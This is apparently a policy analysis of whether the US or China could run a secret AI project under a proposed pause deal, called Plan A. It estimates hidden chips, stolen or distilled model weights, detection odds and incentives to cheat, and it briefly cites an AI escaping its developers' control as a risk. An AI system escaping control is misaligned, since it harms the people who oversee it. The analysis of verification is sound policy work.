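The tripling is an assumption, but the gap between the two answers comes entirely from the share of progress that works at small scale, which nobody knows well. Plan A lists this share among its open questions, which include how much software progress would slow if governments limited very large experiments and how to encourage methods that help only large legal projects.

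They also say that most of the uncertainty in their sixfold slowdown comes from the current rate of software progress. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the main conclusions of the AI Futures Project's timelines model held when the model was considerably simplified, but that measuring algorithmic progress remained a key uncertainty. At current rates of progress, METR expects software efficiency to rise between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. A deal would slow this progress, but with estimates this far apart, it is hard to be confident about how much leaked methods would help a hidden team.

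The extra compute at declared sites doesn't slow the hidden team, but it reduces what the team would gain by reaching a given capability level, because AI systems elsewhere would be stronger by then. This benefit would be smaller if the team went all the way to superintelligence while everyone else had paused at human level.

A sudden discovery could also make the number of chips matter much less. A reader pointed out that 1.5 million H100e can do at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 calculations), while a human brain may need only one petaFLOP per second. On that estimate, the hidden chips could match the computation of more than a million brains if someone discovered how to write the program.

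An author replied under Mowshowitz's post that big jumps in architecture that work with far less than frontier compute are historically rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and Plan A would not obviously make them try harder. This is fair evidence about human researchers but weaker evidence about a team that has automated part of its research, and the length of the deal gives such a team more time to look. Alexander counts among the plan's main risks that dangerous AI could one day run on a university department's hardware, in which case neither country could check what the other was doing.

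### Stolen weights and distillation

Stolen weights could shorten the project by more than leaked methods could. In Plan A, the declared sites are running AI systems at the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. The hidden team would supposedly not reach that level until 2043. If it copied the weights of one of these systems in 2035, it would get there eight years sooner. The reader's dates put superintelligence one year after that level, so the team might finish as early as 2036.

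Chips would still limit what a secret project could do with a stolen model. If each copy needed eight H100e, 500,000 H100e could run 62,500 copies, but that would leave none for experiments. Even so, tens of thousands of expert AI researchers that never leave the site would be a major asset to the project. The reader who inferred the 2044 date similarly complained that the hidden team seemed to start with weaker AI than the rest of the world was using every day, when it ought to need only "the last mile".

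Plan A assumes that both governments soon trust their protections against weight theft and allow developers to resume scaling in January 2030. It says the exact date matters little, because the governments could stay paused until they were confident. But the plan depends to some extent on the two governments eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. If they never agreed, they would have to choose between a much longer pause and training models that a hidden team might copy.

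Distillation would require no theft, because the team's members could open ordinary accounts with a legal AI system and collect its answers. Plan A expects that monitoring such systems would make it very hard to use them for AI research unnoticed. Monitoring would probably work better against a user who asks for help designing a new training method than against thousands of accounts that ask for solutions to mathematics or programming problems. Plan A calls for better ways to limit what a model can gain from distillation, so it evidently does not treat the problem as solved.

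Distillation would matter even if the team's model did not match the legal AI system. In the doubling example, a distilled model that supplied only the first doubling would cut the wait from 14 years to seven.

### The chance of success

To win, a covert Chinese project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. Plan A puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent "in this particular scenario" and concludes that the strategy would not be worth trying. This often-repeated estimate comes from the scenario's branch on the Chinese project, in a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

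The reply under Mowshowitz's post gives a chance of around 10 percent that the project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040. The two figures are close but not interchangeable, because TED-AI is an easier target than superintelligence and reaching it may not amount to victory.

Both figures combine speed with secrecy, and a faster project is more likely to stay hidden until it finishes. If the United States has a 10 percent chance of finding the project in any given year, a project that takes 14 years has a 23 percent chance of staying hidden to the end, while one that takes seven years has a 48 percent chance. Leaked methods or stolen weights would therefore bring the finish closer and give the United States less time to find the project.

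Plan A estimates that the United States would very probably find a project with 500,000 H100e, but it is less sure of this than of detection in 2040, when it expects lie detectors, and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets, to leave little doubt. A LessWrong commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, in a world that had also dismantled its chip factories. If that held under Plan A, the project would have at most a 30 percent chance of staying hidden. For the overall chance of staying hidden and reaching TED-AI before 2040 to be 10 percent, a project that stayed hidden would need at least a one in three chance of reaching TED-AI by then. Someone who knew only that the project was expected to reach TED-AI in 2043 would probably guess a lower chance.

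China might try a secret project even if the chance of success were low. The reader who quoted the branch argued that China might gain just by signing the deal, because it would slow the United States down, and could run a secret project as well. The reader concluded that the scenario was much more likely than 10 percent, confusing the chance that China tries with the chance that it succeeds. But the argument does weaken Plan A's conclusion that the strategy is not worth trying.

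Cheating is also more attractive if the project can fail without being discovered. If the project had a 10 percent chance of success and the United States would discover it in every other case, cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than nine times the penalty. Suppose instead that the chance of discovery is 50 percent, and that in the remaining 40 percent of cases the project is too slow but goes undetected. Those cases cost the government little beyond the chips and the staff, so a gain of a little over five times the penalty would be enough.

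A hidden project could also pay off even if the deal ended before the project was finished. Plan A gives the deal only about even odds of lasting until 2040. If it collapsed in 2036, the side with a secret team would enter the new race with several years of private research, and it might also have built weapons. Plan A does not settle whether the two countries should agree to limit AI weapons, partly because a cheat could gain an advantage by developing them in secret, which might require AI far less capable than superintelligence.

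Plan A still reports substantial uncertainty, and its authors disagreed among themselves about covert projects. The 10 percent figure is best read as one group's judgement about a well-run deal that begins on time.

### A late start

Covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after labs have an automated coder, according to an author's comment on LessWrong, where the same list of open questions appears as *Additional research for Plan A*. The scenario's deal begins one year before labs have one. The author thinks things look "very good" with that start and would look better still with an earlier one.

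The doubling example shows why delaying a deal could be so damaging. With the same chips and the same slowdown, a team that starts after the first doubling needs seven years instead of 14, and one that starts after the second needs three and a half, because less work remains. If the deal came late, more people would also know the most advanced methods, and a spy could copy better models.

Plan A predicts that governments will be more willing to act later, once AI has visibly changed the world, but acknowledges that this might be too late. The plan is therefore easiest to adopt when its estimate of covert projects no longer holds.

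The diversion estimate assumes that China starts hiding chips only a year before the deal. But Plan A has been public since July 2026 and the two governments are already holding talks on AI, so a government that wanted to cheat on a deal in 2029 could start much earlier.

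## What changes when the same model is applied to an American project

An American government that planned to cheat could also start early, and it would have many more chips to hide. The steps for estimating how far it would get are the same as in the Chinese case, but Plan A does not give the American inputs. Some can come from public data, but others have to be assumed.

### A larger stock of chips

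Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to track chips. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The table applies those shares to the 200 million H100e that Plan A projects worldwide at the start of 2029.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
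| Chips in the country (H100e) | 144 million | 20 million |
| Hiding 1.5 million H100e means hiding | 1 chip in 96 | 1 chip in 13 |
| Chips missed by a search that finds 98.5% | 2.2 million | 300,000 |
| Slowdown against one leading project (20 million, assumed) | 5.7-fold | 26-fold |

The 1.5 million is Plan A's median for a Chinese project, so using it for both countries is only an illustration.

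Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that such a search would reassure both sides, because China would also know where almost all of America's chips were. But if the same percentage of each country's chips stays hidden, the United States has seven times as many hidden chips as China. Under the rule that converts compute into research speed, a team with 2.2 million H100e and a year of work left in early 2030 would finish in late 2035, more than four years before the declared sites are ready, while a Chinese team with 300,000 would need until 2056.

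The Chinese share is less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures in a related Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025 and the United States' at about three quarters. At those shares, 1.5 million H100e would be 1 in 20 Chinese chips and 1 in 100 American chips, so the contrast is smaller but still large.

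China's share could also shrink before a deal begins. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

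A large stock is also harder to count accurately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Inspectors with access to sales records would do much better. If they still could not account for 5 percent of each country's chips, the gap in China would be a million H100e, too few for Plan A's median project. The gap in the United States would be 7.2 million H100e, enough for nearly five such projects.

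Some of the gap would have an innocent explanation, because new chips take time to go into service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming a three-month delay. Its guess for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together is fewer than 4 million. The chips not yet in service therefore had about as much capacity as those three developers combined.

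### Models that nobody has to steal

A hidden Chinese team would have to steal or distil the best American models, while a hidden American team could get them from the company that made them, either with the company's consent or under a legal order. If the American team took a copy before the international agreement began, there would be no monitoring to get past.

Some of those models are not available to the public. The Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* that when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners in a cybersecurity project. Chinese developers can't distil a model without seeing its answers, so withholding a model widens the gap between what the two hidden teams could start with.

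The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead at perhaps eight months in July 2026 and left open whether it would grow or narrow. The dates for Plan A's Chinese project seem to assume a team that starts level with the leading company, about a year from superintelligence. If the Chinese team started eight months further back, it would have 20 months of work to do and an American team would have 12. With 1.5 million H100e and a 7.5-fold slowdown, the American team would finish in seven and a half years and the Chinese team in twelve and a half, so the eight-month lead would become five years.

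The advantage would probably fade during a long deal, as Chinese companies caught up under the common ceiling. By the mid-2030s, a Chinese agency could presumably ask a Chinese company for weights about as good as American ones. The advantage matters most at the beginning, or if the deal collapses early.

Chips and weights would both matter less if somebody found a far more efficient way to build AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement raised this objection to a proposal to keep research secret from the public while each country had officials in the other's labs. Both governments would learn of the discovery, and each could then run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge, so the problem would be the same whichever country was suspected. The commenter thought the deal could survive only if both governments were frightened enough of the technology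 to leave it alone.

### Whether Washington would run such a project

In 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy tried to estimate something close to this. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes their three-hour online workshop. The policy experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

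The organisers asked participants to imagine that an American developer, by the end of 2035, builds the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. They then asked how likely it was that the US government had led the project. To count as leading it, the government had to both decide when development started and stopped and acquire the finished model. Regulating a company closely would not be enough, nor would buying the model afterwards.

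Participants first wrote down their own estimates and reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 earlier American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol, does not require the group to agree. The participants' median estimates averaged 34 percent, with the policy experts averaging 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

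The participants were very unsure. Their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The historical data implied 59 percent when every category of past innovation was weighted equally. The forecasting site Metaculus had 13 percent at the time, on a somewhat different question about "transformative AI". The 34 percent is good evidence that informed people take a government-led project seriously, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

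The probability of a government-led project also covers projects that are not secret, such as the programme that USCC openly recommended to Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a government project with a board that Congress empowers to approve or reject the training of new models, channels for staff to dissent, and a division that develops ways to verify international agreements. A government could announce all of this and still keep the model's weights and its security arrangements secret. Under an agreement, it could declare the site and let Chinese auditors in.

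The forecast does not cover the reverse case, in which a company secretly builds the system and officials deliberately ignore it. Under the workshop's definition, the government would not have led that project, although China would have good reason to call it covert. The question also did not assume an agreement with China, which might make an open project illegal and a secret one more tempting.

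Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project. Multiplying that by 34 percent gives about 16 percent. This is at best a rough guide to how likely secrecy would be, because a military programme can be publicly known in outline, and the civilian Energy Department does classified work on nuclear weapons.

The workshop also estimated what form the project would take:

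| Form | Chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during development | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |

A single government laboratory would involve the fewest outsiders, but four participants said such labs are far behind companies in compute and especially in talent. A consortium would have the best researchers, and one participant noted that it might need only coordination, not government money. But it would also have to bring in rival companies and their staff, any of whom could reveal the project. The arrangements best able to build the system are therefore generally the hardest to hide.

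### Where it could hide

Most of the records that would expose hidden chips belong to American companies and their suppliers. A Chinese smuggler has to evade those records, but the US government might persuade Nvidia to alter its own. TSMC's records provide a partial check, because the Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. To hide a large order completely, the US government would also need false figures from TSMC, or enough ordinary losses and delays to explain the gap between TSMC's figures and Nvidia's.

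A secret American project might not have to falsify any chip sales. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and they rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company's name and does not track who uses them. An agency could rent capacity at a publicly known data centre through a classified contract. Chinese analysts might then count the chips correctly and still miss the project. Monitoring equipment would make this much harder at declared sites, but only once engineers had installed it.

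American cloud companies also commonly build data centres abroad. Plan A begins as a deal between two countries and brings in others later. Until then, American-owned chips in allied countries might appear in neither side's declaration. Chinese companies can rent capacity abroad too, but they own less of it.

Amazon has announced that it will invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity, with construction to begin in 2026. Only part of this capacity would be classified, because it is for Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and also for GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work.

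The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. As a rough estimate, 1.3 gigawatts would run nearly 2 million H100e at that rate. If the 10 gigawatts covers only the chips, the number is closer to 1 million, because Epoch AI says that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips are rated for. Newer chips would do more computation with the same electricity.

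The announced government capacity is therefore about as large as the entire hypothetical secret Chinese project in Plan A. Nothing suggests that Amazon's customers plan to use this capacity to build superintelligence, and agencies have plenty of ordinary work for it. But China could hardly ignore it. Friedman lists inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the issues any deal would have to settle. If Washington kept Chinese auditors out of its Top Secret data centres, Beijing would know roughly how much compute they held but not what it was being used for.

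A new data centre of several hundred megawatts would also stand out less in Tennessee or Texas than in China. America has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

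Electricity would not hold an American project back either. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a single site drawing 7.4 gigawatts, several times what 1.5 million H100e would need. It concludes that the government could supply this power by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put national defence orders first. That would work for an open project, but if the project were secret, the government would have to explain to utilities and equipment makers why their other customers had to wait.

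### Who would give it away

The US government owns little of the compute a secret project would need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found, in a dataset of 500 systems, that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing has risen rapidly while the share held by governments and universities has fallen. Someone at a cloud company would have to set aside the chips, and someone at an AI company would have to hand over the weights. Investors in both companies would want to know why so much capacity was earning less than expected, unless the government paid full price.

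If the government did pay, Congress would probably have to supply the money. A few members and staff could approve it in a classified budget, but a project costing tens of billions of dollars is hard to fit among smaller programmes. If the government instead compelled companies to take part, one that objected could sue, and then a judge would know about the project too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the government control who gets scarce materials and make companies accept defence contracts, but lawyers dispute how far it could go without Congress or the courts.

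Employees might be the weakest point in an American project's secrecy. Workshop participants expected that some researchers would resign if the government nationalised their company, and that they might join another company or a foreign competitor. Someone who leaves a lab in protest knows a good deal about what it was doing. Military control might also exclude foreign nationals, which one participant called a serious drawback because many of them work at the leading labs. Excluding them would slow the project, an effect the chip-based calculation omits, and colleagues would notice who had suddenly left the team and who had stayed.

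China might still not find out about a secret American project. Members of Congress can keep secrets, and a newspaper story about a mysterious contract would be weak evidence. China would also have to gather evidence of its own.

China's best source of information about a secret American project is probably people. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading American labs, and that other powers have too. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed traditional espionage and newer methods such as distillation among the ways China obtains American AI. A spy in the company that supplied the weights might reveal a hidden model, though distillation would not.

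*Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues for relying more on human sources because AI will make technical spying cheap but bury its results in noise and disinformation. The article also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign spies will operate. That would make it harder for China to recruit the people it needed, especially in a small team that the government had vetted.

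China could also gain access to an American project through its equipment. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built from existing supply chains could contain Chinese parts made for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. A secret project in a hurry would have to accept the parts or wait. A Chinese supplier could infer that someone was building something big even from harmless orders for transformers and cooling equipment.

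Outsiders can also learn a lot from what Americans publish. The Federal Reserve charted planned AI clusters outside China up to 2030 but left out China's because it lacked information. But this openness covers commercial projects whose owners want publicity. Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres still covers less than half of the world's estimated AI compute. Satellites could add unannounced sites, but they would not show whose work the chips were doing.

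American security officials face a trade-off, because the protections that Harris and Harris recommend would also remove China's best means of confirming that the United States has no secret project.

### Speed against the chance of discovery

An American project would have more chips and better starting models, so it would threaten an agreement more than a Chinese project that hid the same percentage of its compute. But it would probably be harder to keep secret, because it would rely on companies and their staff. The greater its speed advantage over the Chinese project, the better China's detection would have to be.

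Suppose each government wants no more than a 10 percent chance that its rival's project stays secret until it finishes. The Chinese project in Plan A needs roughly 14 years, so a 15 percent chance of discovery each year is enough for the United States. The American team with 2.2 million H100e needs only 5.7 years, so China would need about a one in three chance of discovering it each year, more than twice what the United States needs.

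Better counting, if it were possible, would help more than better spying. To leave the United States with only 300,000 hidden H100e, the same as China in the table, inspectors would have to find 99.8 percent of American chips. It would therefore make sense for an agreement to limit the number of chips each side may leave unaccounted for, rather than the percentage. This would hold the United States to a stricter standard in percentage terms, and American officials might object to that.

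The numbers that matter most here seem to have no published estimates. They include the share of American chips that a competent US government could hide from Chinese inspectors, and the chance that Chinese intelligence would discover a project in a given year, which probably depends on whether the project used one company or several. It is also unclear how much classified AI compute already exists, how much of it could switch to training, and how many American executives would agree to help break a treaty their government had signed.

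## Why governments and companies choose secrecy

The United States could hide more chips than China could, but neither government will start a secret project unless its leaders think it is worth the risk. Their judgement depends on what they could gain and on what they believe the other side is doing.

### The decision to cheat

Take a state that has signed an agreement and is deciding whether to break it. A secret project pays when

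q·s·(V + r·L) > (1 − q)·C

Here q is the chance that the project stays hidden, s is the chance that a hidden project succeeds, and V is the gain from success. The state's leaders estimate the chance that the rival is cheating as r, and L is the loss that their own project would prevent if the rival is cheating. C is the penalty if the rival finds the project.

Suppose q and s are both 0.3, V is 100, C is 20 and L is 150. The chance of both staying hidden and succeeding is then 9 percent, close to Plan A's estimate for a Chinese project. If the leaders are sure that the rival is honest, r is 0. The left side is 0.09 × 100 = 9, the right side is 0.7 × 20 = 14, and they comply. If they see an even chance that the rival is cheating, r is 0.5. The left side rises to 0.09 × (100 + 0.5 × 150) = 15.75, and they cheat. A change in their opinion of the rival is enough to change their decision, and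 with these numbers they switch when r passes 0.37.

Suspicion also raises the chance of discovery needed to deter the state from cheating. The required chance is 60 percent if its leaders trust the rival completely, 72 percent at r = 0.5, and 79 percent if they are certain that the rival is cheating. A verification system that works between two governments on good terms might therefore fail if their relations worsen.

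These values are invented, and the inequality ignores timing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes timing in a game between a leading country and a follower that have both paused. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it works and loses it 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. That is much lower than 60 percent because Gan chose payoffs that make cheating less tempting, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice. At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of avoiding timely discovery.

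Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret effort that begins later catches up faster. A follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it starts when the pause begins, but less than six if it starts two years in. The leader must therefore pay for more monitoring to find the effort in time. After about 19 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, still short of the five years that Plan A's pause lasts.

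Gan's catch-up time is probably too short for the kind of project that Plan A describes. The follower in the game secretly uses research capacity that grows with the country's compute, whereas a team in a tunnel would have a fixed stock of ageing chips. The result applies better to a country that secretly returns its declared data centres to frontier AI work. Gan also finds that closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up 4.4 months from the start.

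### Whether fear of AI would be enough

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected that if the United States and China were willing to sign such a deal, they would be too frightened of AI to attempt a secret project. The LessWrong commenter replied that both countries would always be tempted to cheat. The commenter accepted that countries sometimes keep their word, but said this was a different reason for complying than fear. In the commenter's view, fear affects where the ceiling is set, but whether the treaty holds depends on honour, collusion and transparency.

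These reasons affect different parts of the inequality. Transparency lowers q. Honour adds a loss that leaders bear even if nobody finds out. Fear lowers V, and enough fear alone would make leaders comply. Suppose they believe that a successful secret project has a 10 percent chance of escaping their control, and they count that disaster as a loss of 1,000. This lowers V by 100, to zero. Even if they were certain that the rival was cheating, the left side would be 13.5 and the right side 14, so they would comply.

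That defence works only if leaders fear their own project. Many people who worry about a rival's AI are fairly confident in their own engineers, and a system slightly above the agreed ceiling might seem manageable to them. Leaders who were sure the rival was cheating might also reason that the disaster could happen anyway, so their own restraint would do less to prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the case for fear more formally in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers restraint if its rival holds back and races only if its rival races. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that even the winner would probably regret racing, because the rival might attack first, the AI might escape control, and whoever controlled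 it could overthrow democracy at home.

In the paper's numerical example, both states get a payoff of 10 if they hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps those last two figures, which doesn't fit its argument.) A state that thinks its rival is racing with probability r expects 10(1 − r) from restraint and 2(1 − r) + r from racing. Restraint is better until r reaches about 89 percent, so even quite poor verification could be enough to keep both states from racing.

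Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite result. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. If the US government cares mainly about its own survival, it builds the system, even though it thinks China probably would not build one otherwise.

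So the readers' dispute depends on how bad leaders think winning would be compared with losing, and deciding which game the two countries are playing won't settle it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises much the same question of whether the extra chance of winning the race would outweigh the extra risk of catastrophe. Bessent's remark that America cannot pause because China won't is compatible with either game, but it does suggest that r is high in Washington.

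### What China would gain just by signing

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expected China to gain from slowing America, and thought this made a secret project more likely.

But a slower America is a reason for China to sign the agreement, and China would get it whether or not it cheated, unless the United States found the project and ended the agreement. The benefit therefore belongs in C, the penalty for getting caught, which grows with the value China places on the slowdown. If a slower America is worth 30 to China, C rises from 20 to 50 and the right side of the inequality rises from 14 to 35, more than twice the 15.75 that tempted a suspicious government to cheat.

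The objection is still partly right. A government that plans to cheat has at least as much reason to sign as an honest one, so Washington could infer little about China's intentions from its signature. A slowdown also improves the secret project's chances. With half a million hidden chips, the project could hardly beat American companies running at full speed, but it might beat companies that had paused. And if American intelligence took eight years to find the project, China would keep what it had gained by then.

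The reader later suggested a more pragmatic view of the deal. The United States would give up part of its lead so that the world could have several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. On that view, some Chinese cheating is an expected drawback and doesn't make the deal a mistake.

The same reasoning is less reassuring about the United States, which gives up a lead by signing. An American government that regretted the deal would lose less if its secret project caused the deal to end. If getting out were worth 10 to Washington, C would fall from 20 to 10 and the right side to 7. Cheating would then be worthwhile even for a government that fully trusted China. Such a government might instead withdraw, as the new president does in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, but that would free China to race as well, which successful cheating would not.

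### How suspicion spreads

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response makes the first feel less safe in turn. Secret AI projects are a clear example. If both governments have the values used above and both put r at 0.3, both comply. Suppose a false report about a hidden site then leads one of them to raise its estimate to 0.4 and start a project as insurance. The rival's spies find traces of that project and the rival starts its own, so the first government's mistaken suspicion becomes true.

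Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the American Manhattan Project for AI proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) might provoke the Chinese effort it was supposed to answer. The post reviewed the evidence in early 2025 and found that the Chinese Communist Party seemed interested mostly in particular uses of AI. It also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noticed that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing intended to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to gain a decisive advantage.

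Companies can benefit from such fears. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The article adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state effort would probably require.

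Specialists still disagree about what China wants. Brookings researcher Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI. Six months earlier, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* had described AGI as a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress. An official could find expert support for setting r at either 0.1 or 0.5.

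A search that finds nothing may not reassure anyone either. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military complex under construction near the Chinese capital might hide an AI data centre. Webster's preliminary review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but Webster adds that the Party would conceal such evidence. It would, which makes the suspicion very hard to disprove. An analyst who puts the chance of a secret project at 20 percent, and thinks a search would expose a real one half the time, should lower that estimate to 11 percent after finding nothing, but one who thinks the Party could hide everything should stay at 20 percent. Chinese analysts could reason the same way about a classified site in Virginia.

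Governments can reduce the danger by opening their sites, which lowers r. They can also try to lower L by convincing the rival that losing the race would not be a disaster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies this with signalling games, in which a leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate a weaker state's sovereignty. It might ensure that it would suffer a loss if it broke its word, or take a loss up front that only a state with peaceful intentions would accept. If L fell from 150 to 50, the left side of the inequality would be at most 13.5, so the suspicious government would comply even if it were certain that the rival was cheating.

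A state with a decisive advantage could ignore its earlier promises. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine anything America could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Delaney suggests one possibility, building American AI systems with a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or creating a successor without that rule. Washington might well refuse, and China would need some way to check that the model America actually used contained the rule.

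### Threats that push work out of sight

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on the threat of sabotage. That threat makes any project a rival can see riskier, so it should discourage open racing, but it also gives a government a reason to continue the same work in secret. Delaney writes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

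A state could hide an AI project by building it underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a state might do this to protect the project, because nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. The paper argues that this would be hard, because a very large underground computer is difficult to cool and expanding it tenfold after construction would be prohibitively difficult. Burying a project would therefore probably slow it down.

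A government could also spread the training over many smaller sites. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would currently be very hard to keep secret, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can easily see. They allow that distributed training or methods that need much less compute could change this.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on each side being able to watch the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says security has to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival states to follow each other's progress and interfere. A government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to make its security stronger than that. Delaney lists hardened data centres and distributed training among the sensible preparations for people who want the United States to race, but a government that planned to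 cheat would need them too.

Chinese intelligence could hardly tell whether an American bunker was built to survive an attack or to break an agreement. Katzke and Futerman describe a related dilemma for an American project: if Chinese spies can get in, China can steal the results and keep pace, but if they can't, China may conclude that it has to attack. Threatening only undeclared sites would instead give governments a reason to declare them, provided that declared sites were safe from attack.

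### Secrecy in 2026

No agreement prohibits hiding AI work today, so the penalty for doing so (C) is close to zero. Almost any gain is therefore enough to justify secrecy.

Companies hide their work mainly from competitors, and they used to hide less of it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion recalled that Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses. Chinese companies still share more. According to Chan, many publish detailed technical reports along with their models' weights, as part of a strategy to get developers worldwide to adopt the models. This openness makes it easier to judge what Chinese companies have released, but it shows little about what the state or the army might be doing.

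Some American models, such as Claude Mythos in April 2026, reach only a few customers, and others never leave the company. Withholding a model costs money. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that AI progress depends on investors who expect a return, and that a model such as Mythos could not earn one without wide release. The need for a return limits how long a company can keep its best system to itself, unless a government pays for it.

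The US government is also keeping its rules for reviewing new models secret. The White House had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier AI by 1 August 2026. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September, the framework was still not public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The government handed over 132 pages of records that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

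On 30 October, the White House's cyber office refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its letter, which listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. One of the exemptions the office invoked for the framework covers classified national security information, so at least part of the text is presumably classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

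The framework may contain nothing alarming, and a government has good reasons not to publish every test it runs for cyberattack or weapons skills. But if a company withholds a model, Chinese officials cannot tell whether the model failed a safety test, is waiting for review or has gone to an American agency.

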